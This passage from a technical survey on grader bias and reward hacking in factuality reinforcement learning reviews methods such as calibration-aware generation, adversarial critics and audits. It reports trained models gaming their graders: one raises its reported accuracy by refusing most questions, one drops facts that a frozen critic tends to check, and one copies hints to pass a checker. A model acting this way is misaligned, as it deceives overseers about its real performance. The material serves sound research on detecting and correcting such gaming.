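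The published KnowRL model also shows how a score can hide such a change. On 500 SimpleQA questions, its correct answers fell from nine to two, while its refusals rose from 10.2% to 93.0% of questions. Its reported accuracy still rose from 2.00% to 5.71%, as its developers had claimed, because the measure leaves out refusals.

The evidence against the reward is weaker for FactGRPO. Most of its loss on TruthfulQA came from the supervised training before reinforcement learning, which had already lowered accuracy to 23.6%. The average reward barely rose over 400 steps in the first of two FactGRPO runs, and the second run, which included the relevance term, gave similar results. The reward gives credit for irrelevant claims, but these appeared in 36% of FactGRPO's biographies, the low end of the range for methods that gave long answers. The data therefore don't show that the reward trained the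 model to pad its answers.

Amatya and colleagues also used only about 11% of the published number of training steps for FactGRPO, and they trained a small set of added weights instead of the whole model. They ran each method once and had to replace some unreleased components. Some published gains did reappear in the methods' original set-ups. FLAME, for example, improved factual accuracy at 70 billion parameters, although it lost much of its claimed helpfulness. The comparison in a common set-up, which did not include Binary RAR, shows that the gains don't transfer easily to smaller training runs, but the methods may still work at full scale.

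### Labelling reliability before answering

In *Only Say What You Know*, Luo, Peng and colleagues (2026) retrained Binary RAR and the VeriScore reward for comparison with their own method, calibration-aware generation. This method teaches a model to mark which parts of its reasoning are reliable before it writes the answer.

For each training example, a model first reasons and answers as usual. VeriScore is then used to measure the share of supported claims in each reasoning step. Steps above a threshold are labeled "reliable" and the rest "unreliable". GPT-5 rewrites the answer using only facts from the reliable steps. The model then learns to produce the reasoning, the labels and the rewritten answer by itself.

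The threshold reflects a trade-off like the one in deciding whether to abstain. If a true step has value u and a false one does harm v, including a step is worthwhile when its probability of being true is at least v/(u + v). Thresholds of 0.4 to 0.5 worked best. A threshold of 0.4 treats the harm of a false step as only two thirds of the value of a true one, and it labels a step reliable even if three of its five claims lack support.

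The table gives averages over five benchmarks, in percent. Recall and F1@K are VeriScore's measures.

| Model and training | Precision | Recall | F1@K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, none | 60.2 | 79.4 | 65.6 |
| Qwen3-8B, VeriScore reward | 60.3 | 78.0 | 65.2 |
| Qwen3-8B, Binary RAR | 62.7 | 76.2 | 65.8 |
| Qwen3-8B, calibration-aware | 70.8 | 73.1 | 69.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, none | 62.9 | 67.7 | 61.5 |
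| Llama-3.1-8B, VeriScore reward | 63.0 | 80.6 | 68.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, Binary RAR | 62.6 | 81.0 | 68.1 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, calibration-aware | 70.4 | 79.0 | 71.8 |

These results are much less favourable to Binary RAR than the original ones. For Qwen3-8B's biographies, Chen, Asai and colleagues reported a rise in precision from 23.8% to 54.2%, while Luo and colleagues found a slight fall, from 30.7% to 29.6%. The two evaluations used different graders and evidence, and researchers may tune a competing method less carefully than their own. Even so, a 30-point drop in hallucination that another group did not find needs a further independent test. On Llama, the gain in F1@K came entirely from recall. Since Binary RAR doesn't reward extra claims, something else in the training probably caused the increase in recall.

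Both parts of calibration-aware generation, the rewritten answers and the reliability labels, seem to matter. Together they raised Qwen3-14B's average F1@K from 67.5 to 73.1, compared with 69.7 for the rewritten answers alone and 68.0 for the labels alone. The labels also influence what the model writes. Changing "unreliable" labels to "reliable" made answers longer, and the reverse made them shorter. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) takes a related approach, in which a model states its confidence in each claim and a filter removes the doubtful ones. It then uses GRPO to reward relevance, verifiability and faithfulness to the model's reasoning.

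Calibration-aware generation doesn't use a grader as a live reward, so the model can't keep trying new answers until it finds a weakness in the grader. But the model can still learn VeriScore's biases from the labels. If the search finds nothing about Lorenz's cello, the true claim about it counts as unsupported and may end up in an "unreliable" step, and the model could then learn to leave it out. Luo and colleagues also evaluated the trained models with VeriScore, which would count that omission as an improvement in precision.

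## Methods that reduce grader bias during training

### Changing what the grader reads

The most direct way to stop a grader from responding to style is to remove the style before grading. A separate model can rewrite each answer as plain claims in one standard form. For example, it can change "It is definitively established that Lorenz won the Keller Medal in 1958", with a journal reference attached, to "Hanna Lorenz won the Keller Medal in 1958". This removes the assertive wording, the layout, the unchecked citation and most clues to authorship.

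Rewording answers can reduce a grader's preference for its own. In *Mitigating Self-Preference by Authorship Obfuscation*, Mahbub and Feng (2025) had five models answer multiple-choice questions about long passages, then choose between their own answer and another model's. They focused on pairs in which only the other model was right. When they replaced two words in the grader's own answer with synonyms, graders recognized their own work less often and chose the correct answer more often. The same edits had much less effect when graders compared two other models' answers, so the edits weren't simply making the answers worse.

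Mahbub and Feng then had the grader paraphrase the other model's answer, so that both answers were in the grader's own style. They expected self-preference to shrink again, but it grew. With no difference in style left, graders chose the answer they agreed with. *Beyond the Surface* also found that restyling helps only in part, lowering the self-preference score from 18.7% to 7.2% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 8.4% to 5.9% for Qwen2.5-7B.

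This blinding can therefore remove errors that depend on wording or authorship, but it leaves shared factual errors in place. A grader that has learned the false 1958 date will still accept it when the claim is stated plainly. Blinding also can't hide a feature that is part of the claim, such as an exact date. It requires an extra model call per answer, and claim extraction can introduce mistakes, such as dropping a date. The rewriting model should record hedges in a separate field instead of deleting them, so that the scoring rule can still use them.

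Evidence can correct a false belief, provided the answer doesn't influence the search. A search for "Lorenz Keller Medal 1958" is more likely to find pages that repeat the wrong year than a search for "Lorenz Keller Medal year". *(Fact) Check Your Bias* (2025) traces one false claim, about a politician and a fraud settlement, through a fact-checking system that searches with model-written text. The system reported conflicting evidence when that text favored the claim, but correctly called the claim refuted when the text was neutral or opposed it. This is a single example, chosen because the verdicts differed, and the passages found by the different searches overlapped heavily.

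FactForm avoids the problem by writing its searches from the question alone. In GRPO, one search can then serve the whole group of answers, which reduces the number of searches and prevents any answer from earning a higher reward because its search was luckier. But a search based on "Who was Hanna Lorenz?" is unlikely to turn up her cello playing. For long answers, a compromise is to turn each claim into a question with the disputed detail removed ("In which year did Lorenz win the Keller Medal?"), though this requires one search per claim.

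More searching doesn't always produce better evidence. Pavlíček and colleagues point out that a claim may depend on several linked passages, one of which shares almost no words with the claim, so a single query can miss it. In their system, a newly found passage can also replace one that the grader needed.

### Training the grader to ignore the cue

A developer can train the grader to discount style instead of editing the answers. Zhou and colleagues, who introduced JudgeBiasBench, started with pairs of answers in which the better one was known. They had GPT-4o write additional bad answers with subtle errors and an exaggerated feature, such as confident wording or cited authorities, and then check that the original good answer was still better. For graders that write out a verdict, they first fine-tuned the model on GPT-4o's reasoning, then trained it using GRPO with a reward of 1 for choosing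 the better answer. For reward models, they used a loss that pushes the good answer's score above the scores of all the bad ones.

The table compares this training with training on the original pairs only. The flip rate is again the share of correct choices that the misleading edits overturn. JudgeBench is a separate test made up of difficult answer pairs in which one answer is objectively correct. All figures are percentages.

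| Grader | Training data | Flip rate | Accuracy, original pairs | Accuracy, edited pairs | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdict | original | 20.7 | 73.1 | 64.9 | 53.4 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, written verdict | with biased examples | 10.8 | 72.1 | 77.4 | 49.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | original | 33.3 | 77.0 | 56.9 | 60.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, reward model | with biased examples | 12.2 | 75.5 | 80.5 | 58.3 |
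| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | original | 31.2 | 79.8 | 60.0 | 60.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, reward model | with biased examples | 9.3 | 77.2 | 83.7 | 56.6 |

Flip rates fell by 48% to 70%, but JudgeBench scores also fell, by 2.6 to 4.0 points, and results on three other general tests were mixed. Adding more biased examples didn't help. For the grader with written verdicts, raising the ratio of biased to original pairs from 1:4 to 1:1 left the flip rate about the same (11.9%) and lowered accuracy on one of the general tests from 60.7% to 53.2%.

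All three debiased graders were more accurate on the edited pairs than on the originals, which is suspicious because the edits were supposed to mislead them. In both the training data and the test, stylistic features such as citations and confident wording were always attached to the worse answer. A grader could therefore do well by treating these features as signs of error, which would be a new bias against true answers that are confident or well sourced. Checking for this would take pairs in which the better answer has the feature.

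The training also doesn't teach the grader new facts. Zhou and colleagues distinguish bias from errors caused by missing knowledge, and their method targets only bias. They used general preference data and did not train a policy with the debiased graders, so the effect on factual rewards is unknown. The method covers only the features that someone thought to include, and a policy may find others during training.

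### Critics that change with the policy

*RLAC* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) keeps training the grader as the policy changes. The policy writes a short biography, and a second model, the critic, picks one claim in it that is likely to be false. An external checker compares that claim with Wikipedia. The critic receives a reward of 1 if the claim fails the check, the policy receives 1 if it passes, and the other model receives 0. As in Binary RAR, a single error can reduce the policy's reward to 0, but the checker examines only the claim that the critic picks.

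The table gives results for eight-sentence biographies by Qwen3-8B, after training on 120 people and testing on 50 others.

| Training | Correct facts | Incorrect facts | FActScore | Checks during training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 22.5 | 12.0 | 0.653 | – |
| Every fact checked | 25.1 | 3.8 | 0.867 | 438,949 |
| Fixed reward model | 23.3 | 8.9 | 0.723 | – |
| Critic trained with the policy | 24.3 | 3.0 | 0.889 | 76,800 |

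The critic scored slightly higher than exhaustive checking while using less than a fifth as many checks. However, the developer also has to train and run a second model, which offsets part of the reduction in work.

In another comparison, continuing to train the critic affected how much the policy wrote. A policy trained against a frozen critic scored 0.825, slightly above the 0.817 of one trained against an adapting critic, but it reached that score by writing less. It averaged 17.8 correct facts, compared with 21.6 for the other policy and 19.6 before training. It had apparently learned to avoid the kinds of fact the frozen critic tended to name.

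An adapting critic still inherits the checker's errors. When Wu and colleagues replaced the checker's verdicts with random ones, the policy's score fell slightly during training, from 0.619 to 0.607. Systematic errors could be worse than random ones, because the critic is rewarded for finding claims that the checker rejects, even if they are true. If Wikipedia doesn't mention Lorenz's cello, the critic could learn to pick that claim every time, and the policy would learn to leave it out. The critic also gets no reward for naming a falsehood that the checker accepts. The evaluation used FActScore too, so it would not have revealed either problem.

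### Several graders

A panel of graders from different developers can outvote an error peculiar to one member, such as a preference for its own answers, but not an error that most members share. Kohli's nine graders shared so many errors that they were worth only about two independent votes. A panel of five also costs up to five times as much as one grader.

A voting rule that requires every grader to accept an answer reduces false acceptances but increases false rejections. This is often a reasonable tradeoff, since systematic false acceptances did much more damage in the arithmetic experiments, though it will penalize true claims that are hard to confirm. It can also require little extra compute, because the second grader needs to read only the answers the first one accepted.

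Ensembles are especially useful when a policy supplies its own reward. In the simplest version, the policy answers a question many times and treats its most common answer as correct. If it confidently believes that Lorenz won her medal in 1958, training rewards 1958 and makes the belief stronger. Tan, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking the Self-Confirming Loop*, tried to interrupt this by training two policies on a shared reward. They pool the answers from both and give each answer

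reward = (1 − α) × (its share of the pool) + α × (1 if it is the majority answer, otherwise 0),

where α is higher when the pooled answers are more confident. Suppose 10 of 16 answers are 1958, the other 6 are 1963, and α is 0.6. Then 1958 earns 0.4 × 0.625 + 0.6 = 0.85 and 1963 earns 0.4 × 0.375 = 0.15. The wrong year still earns far more than the right one. The method also leaves some answers out of each update, keeping more of the majority answers when agreement is strong.

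Qwen2.5-Math-7B's average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose from 25.7% to 37.5%. Training on a single policy's majority answers gave 33.0%, the best earlier self-rewarding method gave 35.3%, and training with the true answers gave 38.9%. However, the chance that at least one of eight attempts was right fell slightly, from 54.8% to 52.8%. The policy became more consistent but didn't solve a wider range of problems, which suggests the method may not help much with questions about facts the policy doesn't know.

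Tan and colleagues also found that when the pooled majority was wrong, the average error in the reward was 50.5%, on a scale where 100% means that every reward was the reverse of the right one. That is lower than the 65.5% from keeping all the answers, but still about half the maximum. Two policies with the same false belief would produce many such majorities. The method requires only moderate extra computation, since each policy writes half of the answers and the researchers merge the two into one model at the end.

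### Correcting the observed rate

None of these methods makes a grader error-free, but a developer who knows the remaining error rates can correct for them. Suppose a grader accepts 70% of a policy's answers, and human labels show a false rejection rate f of 0.16 and a false acceptance rate g of 0.07. If θ is the true share correct, the accepted answers consist of correct ones that the grader did not reject and wrong ones that it let through:

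0.70 = (1 − f)θ + g(1 − θ).

Solving for θ, as *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) does in general terms, gives

θ = (observed − g) / (1 − f − g) = (0.70 − 0.07) / (1 − 0.16 − 0.07) = 0.63 / 0.77 = 0.82.

The policy's raw score is therefore too low. Epidemiologists call this formula the Rogan–Gladen estimator and use it to estimate how common a disease is from the results of an imperfect test.

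The result is only as accurate as the estimates of f and g. If people had labelled 100 correct and 100 wrong answers to estimate them, the 95% interval for θ would run from about 0.74 to 0.90, even if the 70% were exact. Nearly all of that width comes from uncertainty in f, because most of the answers are correct. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* therefore proposes an adaptive way to divide the labels between correct and wrong answers. With very few labels, the formula can produce impossible rates. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026) had only three labelled examples of invented titles in one film catalogue, and three of the four corrected rates were below zero.

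The grader's error rates must also be measured on the same kind of answer as those whose grades the developer wants to correct. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used 164 labelled pairs of review comments to correct a model's verdicts on 65,704 pairs. None of the labelled pairs consisted of two human-written comments, so the researchers had to assume that the measured error rates also applied to pairs of that kind.

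*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) shows how badly this assumption can fail. Two graders marked biology answers from Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B. Gemma's true accuracy was 4.8 points higher than Qwen's. With Mistral Large as the grader, J (1 − f − g) was 0.38 for Qwen's answers and 0.09 for Gemma's.

| Method | Gemma's estimated lead, in points | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
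| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| One correction for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Separate correction for each model | −0.2 | −63.5 to 52.8 |
| Separate labels, PPI++ | 14.9 | 5.9 to 23.7 |

The shared correction made a wrong conclusion look more certain. Dividing by a small J magnifies any mismatch in the error rates. Separate corrections removed the false certainty but left an interval too wide to use. PPI++ starts from the share correct among the human-labelled answers and uses the grader's verdicts only to refine that estimate, so it relies more on the labels when the grader is poor. PPI++ got the direction right, but its interval missed the true value. Fiedler recommends reporting each model's J, and the difference between the J values, before trusting any corrected comparison.

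### Separate rates for each style

Fiedler's argument about two models also applies to two styles of answer from one policy. In the earlier example, a grader has f = 0.05 and g = 0.30 for confident answers, and f = 0.20 and g = 0.05 for qualified ones. If the policy uses each style half the time, the overall rates are f = 0.13 and g = 0.19.

| | Confident | Qualified | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
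| True share correct | 50% | 60% | 55% |
| Accepted by the grader | 62.5% | 50% | 56% |
| After one overall correction | 64% | 46% | 55% |
| After separate corrections | 50% | 60% | 55% |

The overall correction recovers the average exactly but increases the confident style's undeserved lead. It would have no effect in GRPO, because it applies the same shift and scaling to every reward, and GRPO removes both when it subtracts the group's mean and divides by the standard deviation.

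Correcting the reward separately for each style can change which style training reinforces. If the grader rejects a fraction f of a style's correct answers and accepts a fraction g of its incorrect ones, the corrected reward is (verdict − g) / (1 − f − g), where the verdict is 1 for accepted and 0 for rejected. An accepted answer then earns 1.08 if confident and 1.27 if qualified, while a rejected answer earns −0.46 if confident and −0.07 if qualified. The average reward is 0.50 for the confident style and 0.60 for the qualified style. These averages equal the styles' true accuracy, so the more accurate style now earns more.

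This calculation assumes known rates, and real training would be harder. A false confident answer that the grader accepts still earns 1.08, because the correction works on averages and can't identify individual mistakes. It also doesn't fix a shared false belief on one question. The developer also has to name the style in advance and keep measuring the rates, since the policy's false confident answers may be more persuasive at step 300 than at the start.

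### A stopping signal without a panel

Human labels and strong panels are expensive, so Mahmoud and colleagues looked for a sign of trouble in the policy itself. Their self-internalization gap measures how differently the policy writes when it can see the rubric. At each checkpoint, they put the rubric in the prompt and sample ten answers to each of 300 questions. They then compute how probable the policy finds those same answers with the rubric and without it:

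gap = average log-probability per token without the rubric − average log-probability per token with it.

The gap is normally negative. If the averages are −1.2 without the rubric and −0.9 with it, the gap is −0.3. As the policy learns to do what the rubric specifies without being prompted, the gap shrinks towards zero.

In all four main runs, the gap correlated with the reference panel's score at 0.91 to 0.97 and reached its best value within 100 steps of the panel's peak. With the weak grader, the gap stopped closing midway through training, but the grader's scores kept rising until the end. A developer could have used the gap to decide when to stop training, without collecting any extra verdicts.

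The gap doesn't correct any error, and it can't reveal one that the rubric overlooks. In the medical run with the strong grader, the gap kept closing until the last checkpoint as the policy got better at satisfying the rubric, even though factual correctness fell. Each setting had only one training run, so the gap's reliability in other runs is uncertain.

### Why the reward record is not enough

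In September 2026, Moya, Thornley and Lin proved in *Verifier Errors in RLVR* that no signal of this sort can be guaranteed in general to reduce false acceptances without also reducing correct answers. Their proof covers any method that uses only what training with a fixed yes-or-no grader produces, including the questions, answers, verdicts, probabilities and gradients.

Suppose the grader accepts both 1963 and 1958 as the year Lorenz won her medal. It gives the same verdicts whichever year is correct, so with the same random choices, training proceeds identically and leaves the same record. A method that correctly makes 1958 less likely and keeps 1963 when she won in 1963 will do the same if she won in 1958, because it uses the same record, and will then suppress the truth. For the same reason, no alarm based on the record can reliably tell whether the grader has accepted any false answers.

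The proof assumes that the grader accepts every correct answer, but allowing false rejections doesn't restore the guarantee. The proof rules out only methods that work whatever the truth is. Moya and colleagues stress that some monitors may still work on some tasks, especially if the developer has other knowledge of what a correct answer requires. The self-internalization gap can therefore be useful in practice, but this isn't guaranteed. Limiting how far the policy moves from its starting point, as a KL penalty does, isn't guaranteed to work either, because it uses no new information about correctness.

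In an audit, someone checks a sample of accepted answers, and training then lowers the probability of those found to be false. Without a correction, this can also suppress correct answers that resemble the false ones. Moya and colleagues therefore remove from the update any component that would change the overall acceptance rate. If the grader accepts every correct answer, a fall in false acceptances must then be matched by an equal rise in correct answers, because the total acceptance rate stays the same.

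The guarantee requires accurate audits that cover all the false acceptances the policy produces, and a correction strong enough to outweigh the reward's effect on the policy. It also assumes idealized training with exact gradients. If the grader rejects some correct answers, total correctness can fall even while false acceptances decline.

Auditing also worked in the language-model experiment, where conditions were less ideal. A small Qwen model had to replace a sequence of digits according to rules, and the grader checked only the last two digits. Each prompt included a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning, so copying the hint earned the full reward. After ordinary GRPO, the grader accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct. Auditing every accepted answer raised the share of correct answers to 97.2%, and auditing a random quarter of them raised it to 95.2%.

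The partial audits worked in a task where one kind of cheating caused the false acceptances, so a quarter of them represented the rest well. False factual answers are more varied, and people are slow to audit them. A training step with 128 questions and eight answers to each produces 1,024 answers. If the grader accepts 60% of them, auditing a quarter of the accepted answers at one minute each takes more than two and a half hours per step. For most runs, it is more realistic to audit at intervals and use the results to decide whether to continue.

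### An audit plan for one run

In this example, a developer trains a model for 400 steps on short factual questions. Before the run, the developer holds out 2,000 questions from training and lists features that might sway the grader, such as confidence, citations, exact dates and language. The rest of the example tracks only confidence.

At the start and every 50 steps, the current policy answers all 2,000 questions and the grader marks the answers. A separate model sorts the answers into confident and qualified. The developer then draws 100 answers at random for labeling from each of four groups (confident accepted, confident rejected, qualified accepted, qualified rejected). Each audit requires 400 labels, and the whole run requires 3,600, or about 60 hours of work at a minute each. Each audit needs fresh answers because the policy changes during training, and labels from the start don't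 describe the current policy.

Labellers look up the facts without seeing the grader's verdicts or the training step. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the labelling form showed the grader's verdict, which tends to bias labels towards it. A second person should repeat some of the labels to show how often people disagree. Labellers mark answers they can't settle as unresolved instead of wrong. The developer counts abstentions separately so that a policy can't appear more accurate just by answering less.

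Here are invented results from two of the audits.

| | Start, confident | Start, qualified | Step 200, confident | Step 200, qualified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,400 | 600 |
| Accepted by the grader | 600 | 500 | 1,050 | 300 |
| Correct among 100 accepted | 80 | 96 | 70 | 95 |
| Correct among 100 rejected | 10 | 24 | 10 | 30 |
| Estimated share correct | 52% | 60% | 55% | 62.5% |
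| False acceptance rate | 25% | 5% | 50% | 7% |
| False rejection rate | 8% | 20% | 5% | 24% |

The developer has to scale each sample up to the size of its group before combining them. Among confident answers at step 200, 70% of the 1,050 accepted answers are correct, so 315 are wrong. Of the 350 rejected answers, 90% are wrong, which adds another 315 wrong answers. The grader therefore accepted half of the 630 wrong answers.

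Between the two audits, the share of answers that the grader accepts rose from 55% to 67.5%. The estimated share of correct answers rose only from 56% to 57%, a change with a margin of error of about six points. Confident falsehoods account for 195 of the 250 additional accepted answers. The policy now writes more confident answers, and the grader accepts twice as large a share of the wrong ones as it did before.

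The developer should write down the reasons to stop before training begins, when there is no promising reward curve to defend. For this run they could be:

- the estimated share correct falls by more than the margin of error;
- acceptance rises by at least ten points without a clear rise in the share correct;
- the false acceptance rate of any style doubles while that style becomes more common;
- abstentions rise sharply while the number of correct answers falls.

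The audit at step 200 meets the second and third conditions, so the run stops. The developer goes back to the last checkpoint at which the audited share of correct answers had clearly improved, or to the starting model if there was none, and reads the 30 confident falsehoods in the sample to find what they have in common. If most of them cite a source, the developer should either let the grader open the source or hide the citation from it. If they repeat a common misconception, the developer should give the grader better evidence. The changed grader should then mark the same 400 labelled answers again before it supplies more reward, and the next audit should include any new feature the developer found in the falsehoods.
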